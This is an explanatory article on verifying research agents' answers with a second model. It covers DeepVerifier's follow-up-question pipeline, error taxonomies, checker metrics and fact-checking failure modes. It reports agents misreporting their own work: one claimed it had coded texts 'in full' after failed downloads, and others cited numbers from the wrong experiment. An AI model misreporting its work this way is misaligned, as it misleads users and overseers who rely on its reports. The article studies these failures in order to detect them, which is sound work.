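# Checking an AI agent's sources with follow-up questions answered by a second model

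## What does it mean to check an agent's sources with a second model?

A research agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that searches the web, reads pages and uses other tools over many steps to answer a question. It returns an answer and a list of sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "deep research". In principle, a reader can open the sources and see whether they support the answer, but there can be many to open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted about 41 links per query from OpenAI's agent and 113 from Google's. Checking with a second model automates this work. Another language model, with its own search tools, receives a few narrow questions about the sources, and its replies are the grounds for accepting or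 rejecting the agent's answer.

### Research agents and their records

Many research agents consist of several models that pass text to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three leading open-source systems. In all three, a searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a researcher turns the result into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They liken this to a game of telephone, because a fact or its citation can change at every hand-over. They also checked a sample of sentences from each component against the material it had received. Summaries of single documents were fairly accurate, with mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that writes the research notes made mistakes in 71% of sentences, counting lost citations as well as unsupported statements. These rates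 are rough because a model labeled the sentences, and its labels exactly matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a trial set of 50.

An agent's record, which papers usually call a trajectory, is the full log of what it did, including its searches, the pages it visited and the facts it took from them. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected records for 90 tasks from an open-source agent called Cognitive Kernel-Pro. The average record had 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly six million English words. The largest had 60 million tokens.

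Nobody reads that while waiting for an answer, and Wan and colleagues call live human supervision of long runs infeasible. They had two research staff review the failed runs afterwards and compare them with a human's worked solution. On average, 63% of the mistakes one annotator marked overlapped with the other's. Wan and colleagues consider this fairly high agreement, but it means a careful reader who already had the solution could miss a good part of what a colleague found. Outsiders often have no record to read. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that only 38% release the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

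Some faults are nearly impossible to detect without the record of the agent's work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which an agent wrote that it had coded two historical texts "in full", although the log shows that the downloads broke off partway. A model that graded the report without checking the log gave it full marks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the numbers in papers by AI agents with the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, so searching for the number alone would have found it without revealing the error.

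### Three things that can be wrong with a source

A claimed source is a page or document that the agent presents as the basis of its answer. It is only "claimed" because the agent may have found the page after producing the answer. Rao and colleagues point to earlier work in which, for up to 57% of the citations in search-backed answers, the model had produced the statement from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match.

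**The source does not exist.** In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. Models also invent web addresses. Across ten models and agents, Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of cited addresses, depending on the system, did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They treat those addresses as invented, though a few were probably real pages that the archive missed. Other links fail even though the page once existed, which was true of most of the 10.1% of links from OpenAI's agent that failed. Invented sources are the easiest fault to catch. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that tests links, and three models that could call it while writing cut their broken links to under 1%.

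**The source exists but does not support the claim.** *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported about 91% vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an article by its number in PubMed, the index of medical literature. The number is real but belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Among 4,863 citations from biomedical agents, only 0.7% did not lead to a real paper, but a model acting as judge found that 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claim. People make this mistake too. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) cites an analysis of prestigious science journals that put the average rate of such errors at 25%.

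**The source supports the claim but is wrong.** Early in 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anyone who followed the link would have found that the article matched what the chatbots reported.

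An answer can also be right when its source is bad. In Jeong's example, the vaccine figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave pointed elsewhere. Checking sources therefore provides evidence about the answer, but someone still has to decide how much a bad citation should count against it.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

The case for checking an agent's sources with a second model rests on the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, which Jason Wei (2025) calls the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to fill in but very little time to check. If the second model had to redo the whole investigation, the check would take as much work as the original and could go wrong in the same places.

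In some web research, answers are hard to find but easy to check. BrowseComp is a test with questions whose answers are very hard to find online. One question asks for a video game released in 1992, and the clues include that the first game in its series appeared in a famous record book and that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean going through hundreds of candidates, but a few searches are enough to confirm or rule out a particular title.

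Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared how many tool calls (uses of the search tool) a model needed to solve a question and to check a proposed answer. On BrowseComp, the open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to solve and 18 to check. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that takes much less searching, another open model, K2, needed almost as many calls to check (5.8) as to solve (6.2).

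In one test, using a checker improved accuracy more than making extra attempts did, and took fewer tool calls. When GLM-4.5 tried each BrowseComp question eight times and the most common answer won, it got 35.7% right. Weighting the votes by a checker's confidence raised that to 45% with about 100 extra calls. Using about 560 extra calls for more attempts, with no checker, reached only 40.8%. The test used a sample of 100 questions, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

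Some tasks take as much work to check as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Wan and colleagues mention an agent that has to identify a researcher's earliest publication and relies on incomplete secondary sources. A checker can confirm with one look-up that the paper exists and has the right date, but has to repeat the search to confirm that nothing earlier exists. Questions about what is "first", "only" or "largest" tend to have this problem. The checker can still ask something easier, such as whether the page that the agent used is a complete list of publications. A "no" is a good reason to doubt the agent's answer, but a "yes" helps only as far as the list can be trusted.

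A second reason to keep the questions narrow is that, in tests by Hirsch and colleagues, only the components that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. Answering a question about a single named page is a similar task.

### The method, and what "second" means

DeepVerifier, the checker that Wan and colleagues built, has three parts. A question writer looks for weak points in a summary of the record and drafts up to three follow-up questions, each tied to a named source. An answering agent, which can search the web, looks up the answers. A judge then reads these replies alongside the original answer and scores the original, rejecting it if the score is low. For the vaccine claim, the question writer might ask whether the article with that PubMed number reports an efficacy of about 91%. The answering agent would open the eye study and reply that it does not, and the judge would have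 to weigh that reply.

The term "second model" can be misleading, because the same model can do both jobs. In DeepVerifier's main test, the research agent and the checker both ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the answering agent was the same Cognitive Kernel-Pro software that had produced the answers. The answering agent counted as "second" because it started with a *separate context*, which contained a source and a question but not the draft answer or the reasoning behind it. This keeps it from following an argument that already sounds convincing. DeepVerifier's judge lacks this protection because it sees the answer and a summary of how the agent reached it.

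A checker has a *separate model* if it runs on a different model from the research agent, ideally one from another developer, in the hope that the two will not misread the same sentence in the same way. In Jeong's citation audit, switching to a judge from a different model family lowered the measured share of real papers that failed to support their claims from 15.9% to 10.6%. No medical experts have labelled these citations, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

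*Separate evidence* means the checker relies on sources that do not derive from the research agent's. For the hot-dog ranking, an official list of the year's eating contests would qualify. A blog post that repeats Germain's article would not, even though it has a different address and author. Using a new model with a clean context offers no protection if that model opens the same false page and believes it.

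A system can have a separate model, separate context or separate evidence without having the other two. DeepVerifier's answering agent has separate context by design, but whether it reaches separate evidence depends on the question and on what it finds. If a model from another developer rereads the same paper and can see the draft answer, only the model is separate. A research agent that consults an unrelated register halfway through its work has separate evidence, but it is still the same model in the same conversation.

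All three are meant to avoid shared errors, which are mistakes that the research agent and the checker both make for the same reason. A checker can still be useful without being independent. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the checker raised accuracy even though it used the same framework and search tools as the research agent, differed only in its instructions, and saw the proposed answer.

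### Counting catches and false alarms

To measure a checker, researchers run it on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The numbers below are invented. A research agent has answered 100 questions, 40 of them wrongly, and a checker has checked every answer.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Answer is right | 12 | 48 | 60 |
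| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The *catch rate*, called recall in papers, is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The 10 wrong answers that it accepted are *missed errors*. The 12 right answers that it rejected are *false alarms*, and they make up 20% of the right answers. *Precision* is the share of rejections that were justified, here 30 of 42, or 71%.

Neither catch rate nor precision means much alone. A checker that rejects every answer has a catch rate of 100%, and one that rejects a single obviously wrong answer and accepts the rest has a precision of 100%. Papers therefore often report F1, a kind of average of the two that is high only when both are high. Here F1 is 73%. Papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, which is 78% in the table.

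Precision also depends on how often the research agent is wrong. Suppose the same checker still catches 75% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, but now checks a better agent that gets only 20 of 200 questions wrong. It rejects 15 wrong answers and 36 right ones, so precision drops from 71% to 29%. Precision figures from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless the agents made mistakes about equally often.

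All these measures score the verdict on the answer, not the quality of the sources. Suppose a checker rejected the vaccine answer because its citation leads to an eye study. If the test counted the answer as right, the rejection would count as a false alarm, even though the checker had found a real fault.

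## How are questions written from the agent's own record?

The simplest way to check an answer is to give a model the task, the answer and the record, and ask whether the answer is correct. Wan and colleagues found that a model given such broad instructions tends to solve the whole task again and make the same errors as the agent. To avoid this, they designed DeepVerifier's question writer to search the record for places where the agent may have gone wrong and write questions only about those places.

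### Three prompts

The question writer is a language model that receives three prompts, or written instructions, one after another.

With the first prompt, the model summarizes the record step by step, listing the online sources the agent visited and the key information it took from each. Wan and colleagues want the summary to contain facts, numbers and quotations, without interpretation. They need a summary because the average record is too long for a model to process at once. But the printed prompt has a single slot for the whole record, so a long record must go in piece by piece or with parts cut out. Wan and colleagues do not explain how this is done in their description of the method.

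The second prompt contains the summary and a list of known error types. The model has to pick out suspicious behaviors and match each with exactly one error from the list. If it finds none, it must return "No potential errors found". The prompt, as printed, includes neither the task nor the agent's answer, so the model has to check a list of pages and facts without them, although it can often infer the task from the searches.

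The third prompt adds the task and the answer. The model must propose the fewest pairs of source and question needed to verify the answer, up to three. It can assume that an agent with web access will look up the replies. Each must be a yes-or-no question that the source can settle, which makes the replies easy to use, though the wording may sway them. Wan and colleagues give "Does source X state claim Y?" as a typical question. The prompt calls the sources "additional" and doesn't prevent the model from naming a page that the agent never opened.

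### Where the list of errors comes from

The error types in the second prompt come from real failures. Wan and colleagues took their 90 tasks from WebAggregatorQA, a test introduced in *WebAggregator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its questions require an agent to collect facts from several pages and combine them, for example by calculating a standard deviation. Human annotators checked the 159 questions, and each comes with a reference answer, a worked solution and supporting web addresses. Wan and colleagues' agent got about 44 of the 90 tasks right and 46 wrong.

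The two research staff who reviewed the failed runs looked for specific mistakes, such as missing a key piece of evidence, using an invalid source or misreading an instruction. Their merged notes contain 555 error points, or about 12 per failed run, including points that only one of them marked. Their lists overlapped by 63%. If the lists were about equally long, each had about 405 points and they shared about 255, so more than half of the 555 were marked by only one reviewer.

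Two annotators with several years of experience in AI research turned these points into a list of types, starting from clusters of 50 points. Over several rounds they merged similar labels, dropped poor ones and sharpened the definitions. People did most of this work, although Wan and colleagues call the list "automatically constructed" in their abstract and kept that phrase in the version published in July 2026.

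The result has five classes, divided into thirteen subclasses. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from the form of the questions, and Wan and colleagues did not test it.

| Class | What goes wrong | Can a yes-no question about one source expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | The agent consults the wrong evidence or relies on generic searches and secondary pages | Often, if the question names a better source |
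| Reasoning | The agent concludes too early, misinterprets a page or makes an unsupported claim | Yes for a misread page, rarely for a bad combination of correct facts |
| Problem understanding | The agent misreads the task or drifts away from it | Rarely, because the sources may be fine |
| Action errors | The agent uses the wrong tool, or a command fails | Rarely, and the record shows it more directly |
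| Step limit reached | The agent runs out of steps without a valid answer | No |

Most failures occur in finding sources, and the next largest class is reasoning. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents most often fail early, when they choose what to read. If so, their method suits the problem, because a question that names a better source directly tests a bad one.

The annotators' instructions may have inflated this class, however. They listed finding sources first among the things to look at, and annotators had to say how the agent's run differed from the human's. An agent that read different pages from the human would therefore differ in its sources even if its pages were good.

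Wang and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 28.3% of the questions right in their agent framework, and still only 42.1% when they gave it all the reference material. This suggests that most failures would remain even if agents always found the right sources. Both findings can be true, because one run can contain both a poor source and a bad inference, and a count of error points doesn't show which one made the answer wrong.

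### A worked example

The search for a researcher's earliest publication shows how much depends on the choice of question. The details that follow are invented. The task is to name the earliest publication of a hydrologist called Marta Velling, and the summary of the agent's record has three steps:

- **Step 1.** Source: search results for Velling's publications. Information: a link to her page on a scholarly profile site.
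- **Step 2.** Source: the profile page. Information: 62 publications, the oldest of them a 1998 paper on river sediment.
- **Step 3.** Source: the journal's page for that paper. Information: the title, year and author match.

The agent answers with the 1998 paper. Velling actually published a conference paper in 1994, but the profile site never indexed it.

In response to the second prompt, the model might flag that the agent treated the profile site's list as complete and match this with reliance on a secondary source. It then has to write a question.

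A weak question would be "Does the profile page list the 1998 paper first?" It follows every rule in the prompt, since it names a source and has a yes-no answer. But it only tests whether the original agent copied the page correctly, which it did, so the answering agent opens the page and correctly replies yes. Checking the journal's page for the year of the paper would be no better. Two correct replies of "yes" would give the judge good reason to accept the original agent's answer, even though it is wrong.

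A strong question would be "Does the CV on Velling's department website list any publication before 1998?" The reply is that it lists a conference paper from 1994. The judge can now reject the answer, and the reply also contains the correct one.

The two questions differ in how much the reply depends on whether the agent is right. Suppose that 40% of answers like this one are wrong. The profile page lists the 1998 paper first whether or not an earlier paper exists, so a "yes" to the weak question leaves the probability of an error at 40%. For the strong question, suppose that where an earlier paper exists, the CV lists it 80% of the time. Where none exists, suppose that the CV still appears to list one 3% of the time, perhaps because of a misprinted date. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an error after each reply:

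- After a "yes": 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.03), or about 95%.
- After a "no": 0.40 × 0.20 / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.97), or about 12%.

Asking whether a source contains a claim sometimes works well. When a model cites an eye study for a vaccine figure, asking whether the study reports that figure exposes the error. Velling's case is different because the agent reported its source correctly, but the source was incomplete. The error label "secondary source" should help here because it is a hint to look beyond the agent's own pages.

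It is only a hint, though. Wan and colleagues write that each question should decisively confirm or refute a risky claim, but the printed prompt doesn't include this instruction or an example of a good question. The model also has to guess that a CV exists, because the summary doesn't mention one and, in Wan and colleagues' description, the answering agent searches the web, not the question writer.

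### Only three questions

The limit of three questions reduces the computation the check needs. One good question can be enough to reject an answer, but accepting an answer is harder to justify. Suppose an answer rests on eight facts, one of which is wrong. If the question writer picked three facts at random, it would include the wrong one only three times in eight. To do better, it needs useful guidance from the summary and the error list.

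Tying each question to a source leaves errors in combining facts untested. Suppose an agent has to find which of five reservoirs had the most variable water level, and it collects all the right measurements but uses the wrong formula. Questions about the measurements would all get a "yes", and no question could check the calculation because no page contains its result. The judge may still notice the mistake in the summary. Wang and colleagues' result with all the reference material supplied suggests that errors in combining facts are common, at least on tasks that require a lot of it.

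### What the summary leaves out

At 100 words for each of the average record's 33 steps, the summary would be 3,300 words long, while the record has roughly six million words. Much of the difference is probably page clutter, but the summary can also leave out useful evidence.

The summary may leave out the same evidence that the agent overlooked. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the failures of several agents. One type is "observation neglect", in which the agent retrieves relevant evidence and then ignores it. An agent running on the open model MiroThinker-30B did this in 12 of 100 BrowseComp tasks and in 18 of 100 tasks from XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese test of web search. DeepVerifier's summary is supposed to contain the key information that the agent obtained, but the model writing it may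 well list the facts the agent used and skip a line it ignored. If a footnote on Velling's profile page warned that the site covers only papers from 1998 onwards, the agent could ignore it and the summary could omit it.

Yu and colleagues also found that some agents relied on the short extracts in search results without opening the pages. GPT-5-mini did so in 20 of 100 BrowseComp tasks. In a summary, a fact from an extract looks the same as a fact from a full page unless the model notes the difference. Similarly, the agent that claimed to have coded two historical texts "in full" could go undetected if its summary named the texts but left out that the downloads had broken off.

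No later step corrects the summary. The model uses it to look for errors and write the questions, and the judge reads it too, so a mistake in the summary can hide a real error or create a false suspicion. Writing the questions from the task alone would avoid this dependence, but the question writer wouldn't know where this agent had taken shortcuts.

### When nothing looks suspicious

Velling's record is short and its facts agree with one another, so a model could easily return "No potential errors found". Wan and colleagues describe no separate procedure for this case, so those words presumably replace the error list in the third prompt. "Fewest" could then mean no questions, and the judge would score the answer from the summary with no outside evidence. The model could also write questions anyway, but it would have no suspected error to direct them beyond the pages the agent used. Either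 way, the check is weakest when the answer is wrong but the model finds no errors in the record.

Long records have the opposite problem, because almost all of them probably contain something suspicious. The annotators marked errors only in failed runs, so the 555 points can't be used to tell how often the same behaviors occurred in the 44 or so successful runs. An agent can also get a correct answer from a secondary page.

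Yu and colleagues' results suggest that agents often recover from slips. On GAIA, the MiroThinker agent got 63% of the answers right, though only 28% of its steps were free of errors in using tools or reaching pages. On BrowseComp, 75% of its steps were free of such errors, but it got only 17% of the answers right. BrowseComp is much harder, so these figures don't show that slips are harmless, but they do mean that a record with many slips is weak evidence of a wrong answer. DeepVerifier partly allows for this by asking a question about a suspected error before rejecting the answer.

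### Errors that are not on the list

The second prompt has no option for "other". If the profile site has mixed Velling's papers with those of someone with the same name, and the list has no entry for mistaken identity, the model has to file the problem under an error that only partly fits, such as a wrong source, or leave it out. The third prompt does not forbid questions about unlisted errors, so a capable model might still ask whether the 1998 paper is hers, but the process gives it no reason to.

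Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for errors in using tools and reaching pages, and let it report a "New Error Pattern" if none of ten listed types fitted. It did so for 50 of 7,242 faulty steps, or 0.7%. This suggests that their list was nearly complete for such errors, although a model given a list may also tend to stick to it.

Lists of failures from other agents and tasks can look quite different. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived 14 types of failure from about 1,000 long research reports. The most common type, at 19% of failures, was made-up content that sounds professional, such as invented methods or references. Wan and colleagues, whose tasks have short answers, include invented claims in the reasoning class. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also have a separate type, at 9%, for failing to cross-check important or conflicting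 information. The Velling run could fairly be classed as this type.

Some evidence suggests that a list can carry over to new agents. Zhang and colleagues applied their list to 36 records from two agents they had not used to build it, and found no new types. But the proportions can change a great deal. When Yu and colleagues gave two models the same tools and XBench-DeepSearch tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early in 75 of 100 tasks, and MiroThinker-30B did so in one. Someone building a list from MiroThinker's runs on that test could easily have left out stopping early.

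Wan and colleagues' list comes from one agent running on one model. They tested DeepVerifier on different tasks from those behind the list, which reduces the risk of fitting the list to the test. But they used the same agent software throughout, so their results do not show how well the list would work for another agent. They also never tested the question writer without the list, so it is unclear how much the list contributes.

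## How does the second model answer, and who gives the verdict?

Once DeepVerifier has its follow-up questions, an answering agent looks up the replies and a judge uses them to score the research agent's answer.

### The answering agent

The answering agent receives one source and one question at a time, with an instruction to return a brief explanation and a concise answer "based on the source". Its prompt does not include the task, the draft answer, the summary of the record or the suspected errors. Wan and colleagues use Cognitive Kernel-Pro as the answering agent, so it can search the web, take screenshots and run code. In the invented case of Marta Velling, it could search for her department's website, open her CV, take a screenshot if the CV is a scan, and reply that the CV lists a conference paper from 1994.

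The agent needs to search partly because the question writer may describe a source ("the CV on Velling's department website") without giving an address. The printed prompt has no instruction for what to do if the agent can't find the source. The agent might report the problem, answer from some other page, or reply "no" because it saw nothing relevant. It also doesn't have to quote the page, so the judge may be unable to tell whether a "no" came from reading the source carefully or from failing to find it.

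### The judge

The judge reads the task, the draft answer, the summary of how the research agent reached it, and the replies to the follow-up questions. Wan and colleagues also list the suspected errors among its inputs, though the printed prompt does not mention them. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a score:

- 1: completely incorrect
- 2: mostly incorrect
- 3: mostly correct
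- 4: completely correct

An answer is rejected if it scores 2 or below. Wan and colleagues state this cut-off for an experiment in which the research agent tries again after a rejection, and they presumably used it elsewhere too.

The scale has no score for inconclusive evidence. If the answering agent finds none of the three sources, the judge still has to choose between 2 and 3, based on little except the summary. The scale also doesn't separate how correct an answer is from how sure the judge is. Most of the test questions have short answers that are either right or wrong, so "mostly correct" probably means "probably correct".

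The prompt also has no rule for turning replies into a score. The judge has to work out whether a "yes" supports the draft or counts against it. A "yes" supports the draft if the question was whether an article reports the claimed vaccine efficacy, but counts against it if the question was whether Velling's CV lists an earlier paper. An appendix contains a rubric that grades five areas, such as sources and reasoning, from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the printed judge prompt does not include it.

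Unlike the answering agent, the judge has no separate context. It needs the draft answer to give a verdict, but it doesn't need the summary. The summary may help the judge spot a wrong formula, but it may also lead the judge to accept the research agent's reasoning. Wan and colleagues did not test a judge without the summary, so it is unclear whether the summary helps more than it hurts.

### Why hide the draft?

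Answering check questions without the draft in view goes back at least to 2023. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had one model, Llama 65B, draft an answer, write questions about the facts in it, answer those questions and then revise the draft, all without search tools. They compared three ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft and gives each question its own prompt.

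| Test | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists based on Wikidata: share of items that were right | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists based on Wikipedia categories: share of items that were right | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several answers: F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies: factual accuracy score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

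Hiding the draft helped in all four tests, but only slightly in the last two. Giving each question its own prompt made little further difference. It did better than the two-step method on one kind of list and worse on the other, and each list test had only about 55 questions.

A model can correct itself without any new information because it often answers a direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong earlier. When Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right. Asked about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York, but gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked directly. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

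A wrong draft can still mislead newer models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions to hard problems and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. On a selection of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's fell only from 89% to 88%. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. These were mostly reasoning problems, and the effect may be smaller in source checks because the model can compare the draft with the page it reads.

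*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using questions about images that come with misleading text. One model call describes the image and another decides the answer. Hiding the text from the first call helped GPT-5.1 most, helped four other models less and made Kimi-K2.5 worse. For several models, much of the improvement came from splitting the work into two calls. The extra call may also explain part of the Chain-of-Verification result, because the two-step version both hides the draft and adds a call.

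The evidence therefore supports using a separate context, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model. This precaution takes little effort, and other systems use it too. In *OpenSkill* (2026), for example, a fresh session checks an agent's output files without seeing the conversation or code that produced them.

### Yes-no or open questions?

A question can reveal part of the draft. For example, "Does the article report an efficacy of about 91%?" includes the figure being checked. An open question, such as "What efficacy does the article report?", avoids this.

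Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open questions with yes-no questions on the Wikipedia category lists. In the factored version, 22% of the items in the final lists were right with open questions and 19% with yes-no questions. They also give an example in which ChatGPT gave the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida as July 29, 1957, then agreed that it was July 27 when the question included that date.

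Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite tendency. He gave five models legal texts and asked them either to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or to answer yes or no to the first label. In English, the yes-no form raised the number of answers against the first label by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" whatever it means, but his English results for questions of the form "Do you disagree...?" do not fit this well. Answering "no" to those questions meant accepting the first label, and all five models did so less often than they had chosen that label when given both. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

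Braun's test is closer to DeepVerifier's situation because the models were given a text, but all five models date from early 2025 or before and none had to search. A lean towards either "yes" or "no" is unsafe in a checker, because a wrong "yes" about the vaccine figure would hide the error, and so would a wrong "no" about earlier papers on Velling's CV.

One of Wan and colleagues' example questions is open ("What is the exact figure for Y in the latest report X?"), but their printed prompt requires yes-no questions. Open questions also require comparing each reply with the draft. When Dhuliawala and colleagues used a separate prompt for each comparison, the score for biographies rose from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft had brought. DeepVerifier's judge makes all its comparisons in one prompt.

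### From cross-examination to search

In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues adapted courtroom cross-examination to language models. One model, the examiner, questions the model that made a claim. It can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it reaches no clear conclusion, the claim counts as rejected. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76% to 84% of wrong claims, depending on the set of questions. Between 82% and 87% of the claims it rejected were wrong.

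When GPT-3 played both roles, removing the follow-up questions lowered the catch rate by six or seven points. DeepVerifier writes all its questions before the first reply arrives, so it cannot follow up on a surprising reply.

Cross-examination works by finding contradictions, and the examined model answers from memory with its own claim in view. If its errors are consistent with each other, the examiner has no contradiction to find. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and gave eight again when questioned. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examined model had answered at least one question wrongly.

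Search can expose errors that a model repeats consistently, because a retrieved page can contradict the model. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding search, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes several fact-checkers that combine it with questions. QACheck tests whether it has enough evidence and writes more questions if it does not. Papelo uses follow-up questions to find missing evidence, and its developers report better results than from writing all the questions at once. FIRE decides at each step whether to give a verdict or search again. Forcing it to search more raised its cost without making it more accurate.

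### Where a reply goes wrong

An answering agent with search still has to find the right page, read far enough and understand what it reads. Velling's department might have moved her CV, so that the agent finds only a profile with recent papers. The agent might open the CV but stop after the journal articles, before the conference papers. Or it might see the 1994 entry and ignore it because it counts only journal articles as publications. In each case the agent replies "no", which gives the judge a reason to accept a wrong answer. Better search would help only with the first problem, and reading further only with the second.

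Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate such failures. They took 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, two based on Wikipedia and one on real-world claims. For each claim, their system searched a collection of texts and passed up to eight passages to a judge, which labeled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. Rules written in ordinary code then checked the verdict and could change it to "not enough information". In the main test, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 did all the judging.

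The first test made the search easy by using small collections that held only evidence chosen by human annotators. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. The second test repeated the first with the full collections, which included 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The table covers errors on the 228 claims with evidence.

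| What happened to the evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but it did not reach the judge | 2 | 3 |
| It reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

When evidence was easy to find, almost all the errors came after the search. With the full collections, most errors occurred where evidence was missing. The columns are not strictly comparable, because for real-world claims in the full collections, Pavlíček and colleagues could check only whether the system reached the cited pages, not the right passages. A missing page also may not have caused the error, since another page could have settled the claim.

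One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country. The search returned a sentence that contradicts this. The judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. From the final output alone, the mistake would seem to come from the search rather than the judge.

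The rules were themselves a major source of error. In the easy condition, the system gave "not enough information" for 33 claims that had a definite label and complete evidence. The judge declined to decide on 15 of them, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. The most harmful rule applied to claims that contained reporting verbs, and seven of the ten verdicts it blocked were correct. For example, it treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states".

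More searching helped little. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches, the setup in their study most like DeepVerifier's answering agent. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search, and it used almost nine model calls per claim instead of about one. On one of the Wikipedia datasets in the main test, it found the complete evidence for 50 of 62 claims but gave it to the judge for only 42. Across all 293 claims, 71 of its investigations ended because it repeated an action.

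A larger model would probably search better, and DeepVerifier's agent has the advantage of a named source. But size alone does not seem to fix the problems in judging. When ten models with up to 122 billion parameters judged the same passages, eight gave at least one verdict that contradicted their own reading of the evidence. Verdicts can also vary by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the single-search system in the easy condition, the judge received identical input for all 293 claims and changed its verdict on 20. A single score from DeepVerifier's judge could vary in the same way when an answer is close to the cut-off.

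### Checking what the agent read before the verdict

In DeepVerifier, if a page is misread, the mistake goes straight to the judge. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) adds a check in between. Its system, Sauron, checks an agent's record and files against a list of criteria. It groups criteria that need the same evidence, and a model called the investigator looks for evidence for each group. Each finding has to point to an exact place in the record or files. Code checks exact values, and a separate model call checks anything that needs interpretation. That call sees only the finding and the passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. Findings that fail go back to the investigator with an explanation.

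Sauron then judges each criterion separately. In one example, an agent had to report a user's spending. The investigator found that the saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data showed $1,832.48, so the agent failed the criterion that the two should match. The same account look-up also helped show that the agent had consulted the account before reporting the total, so the agent passed a different criterion.

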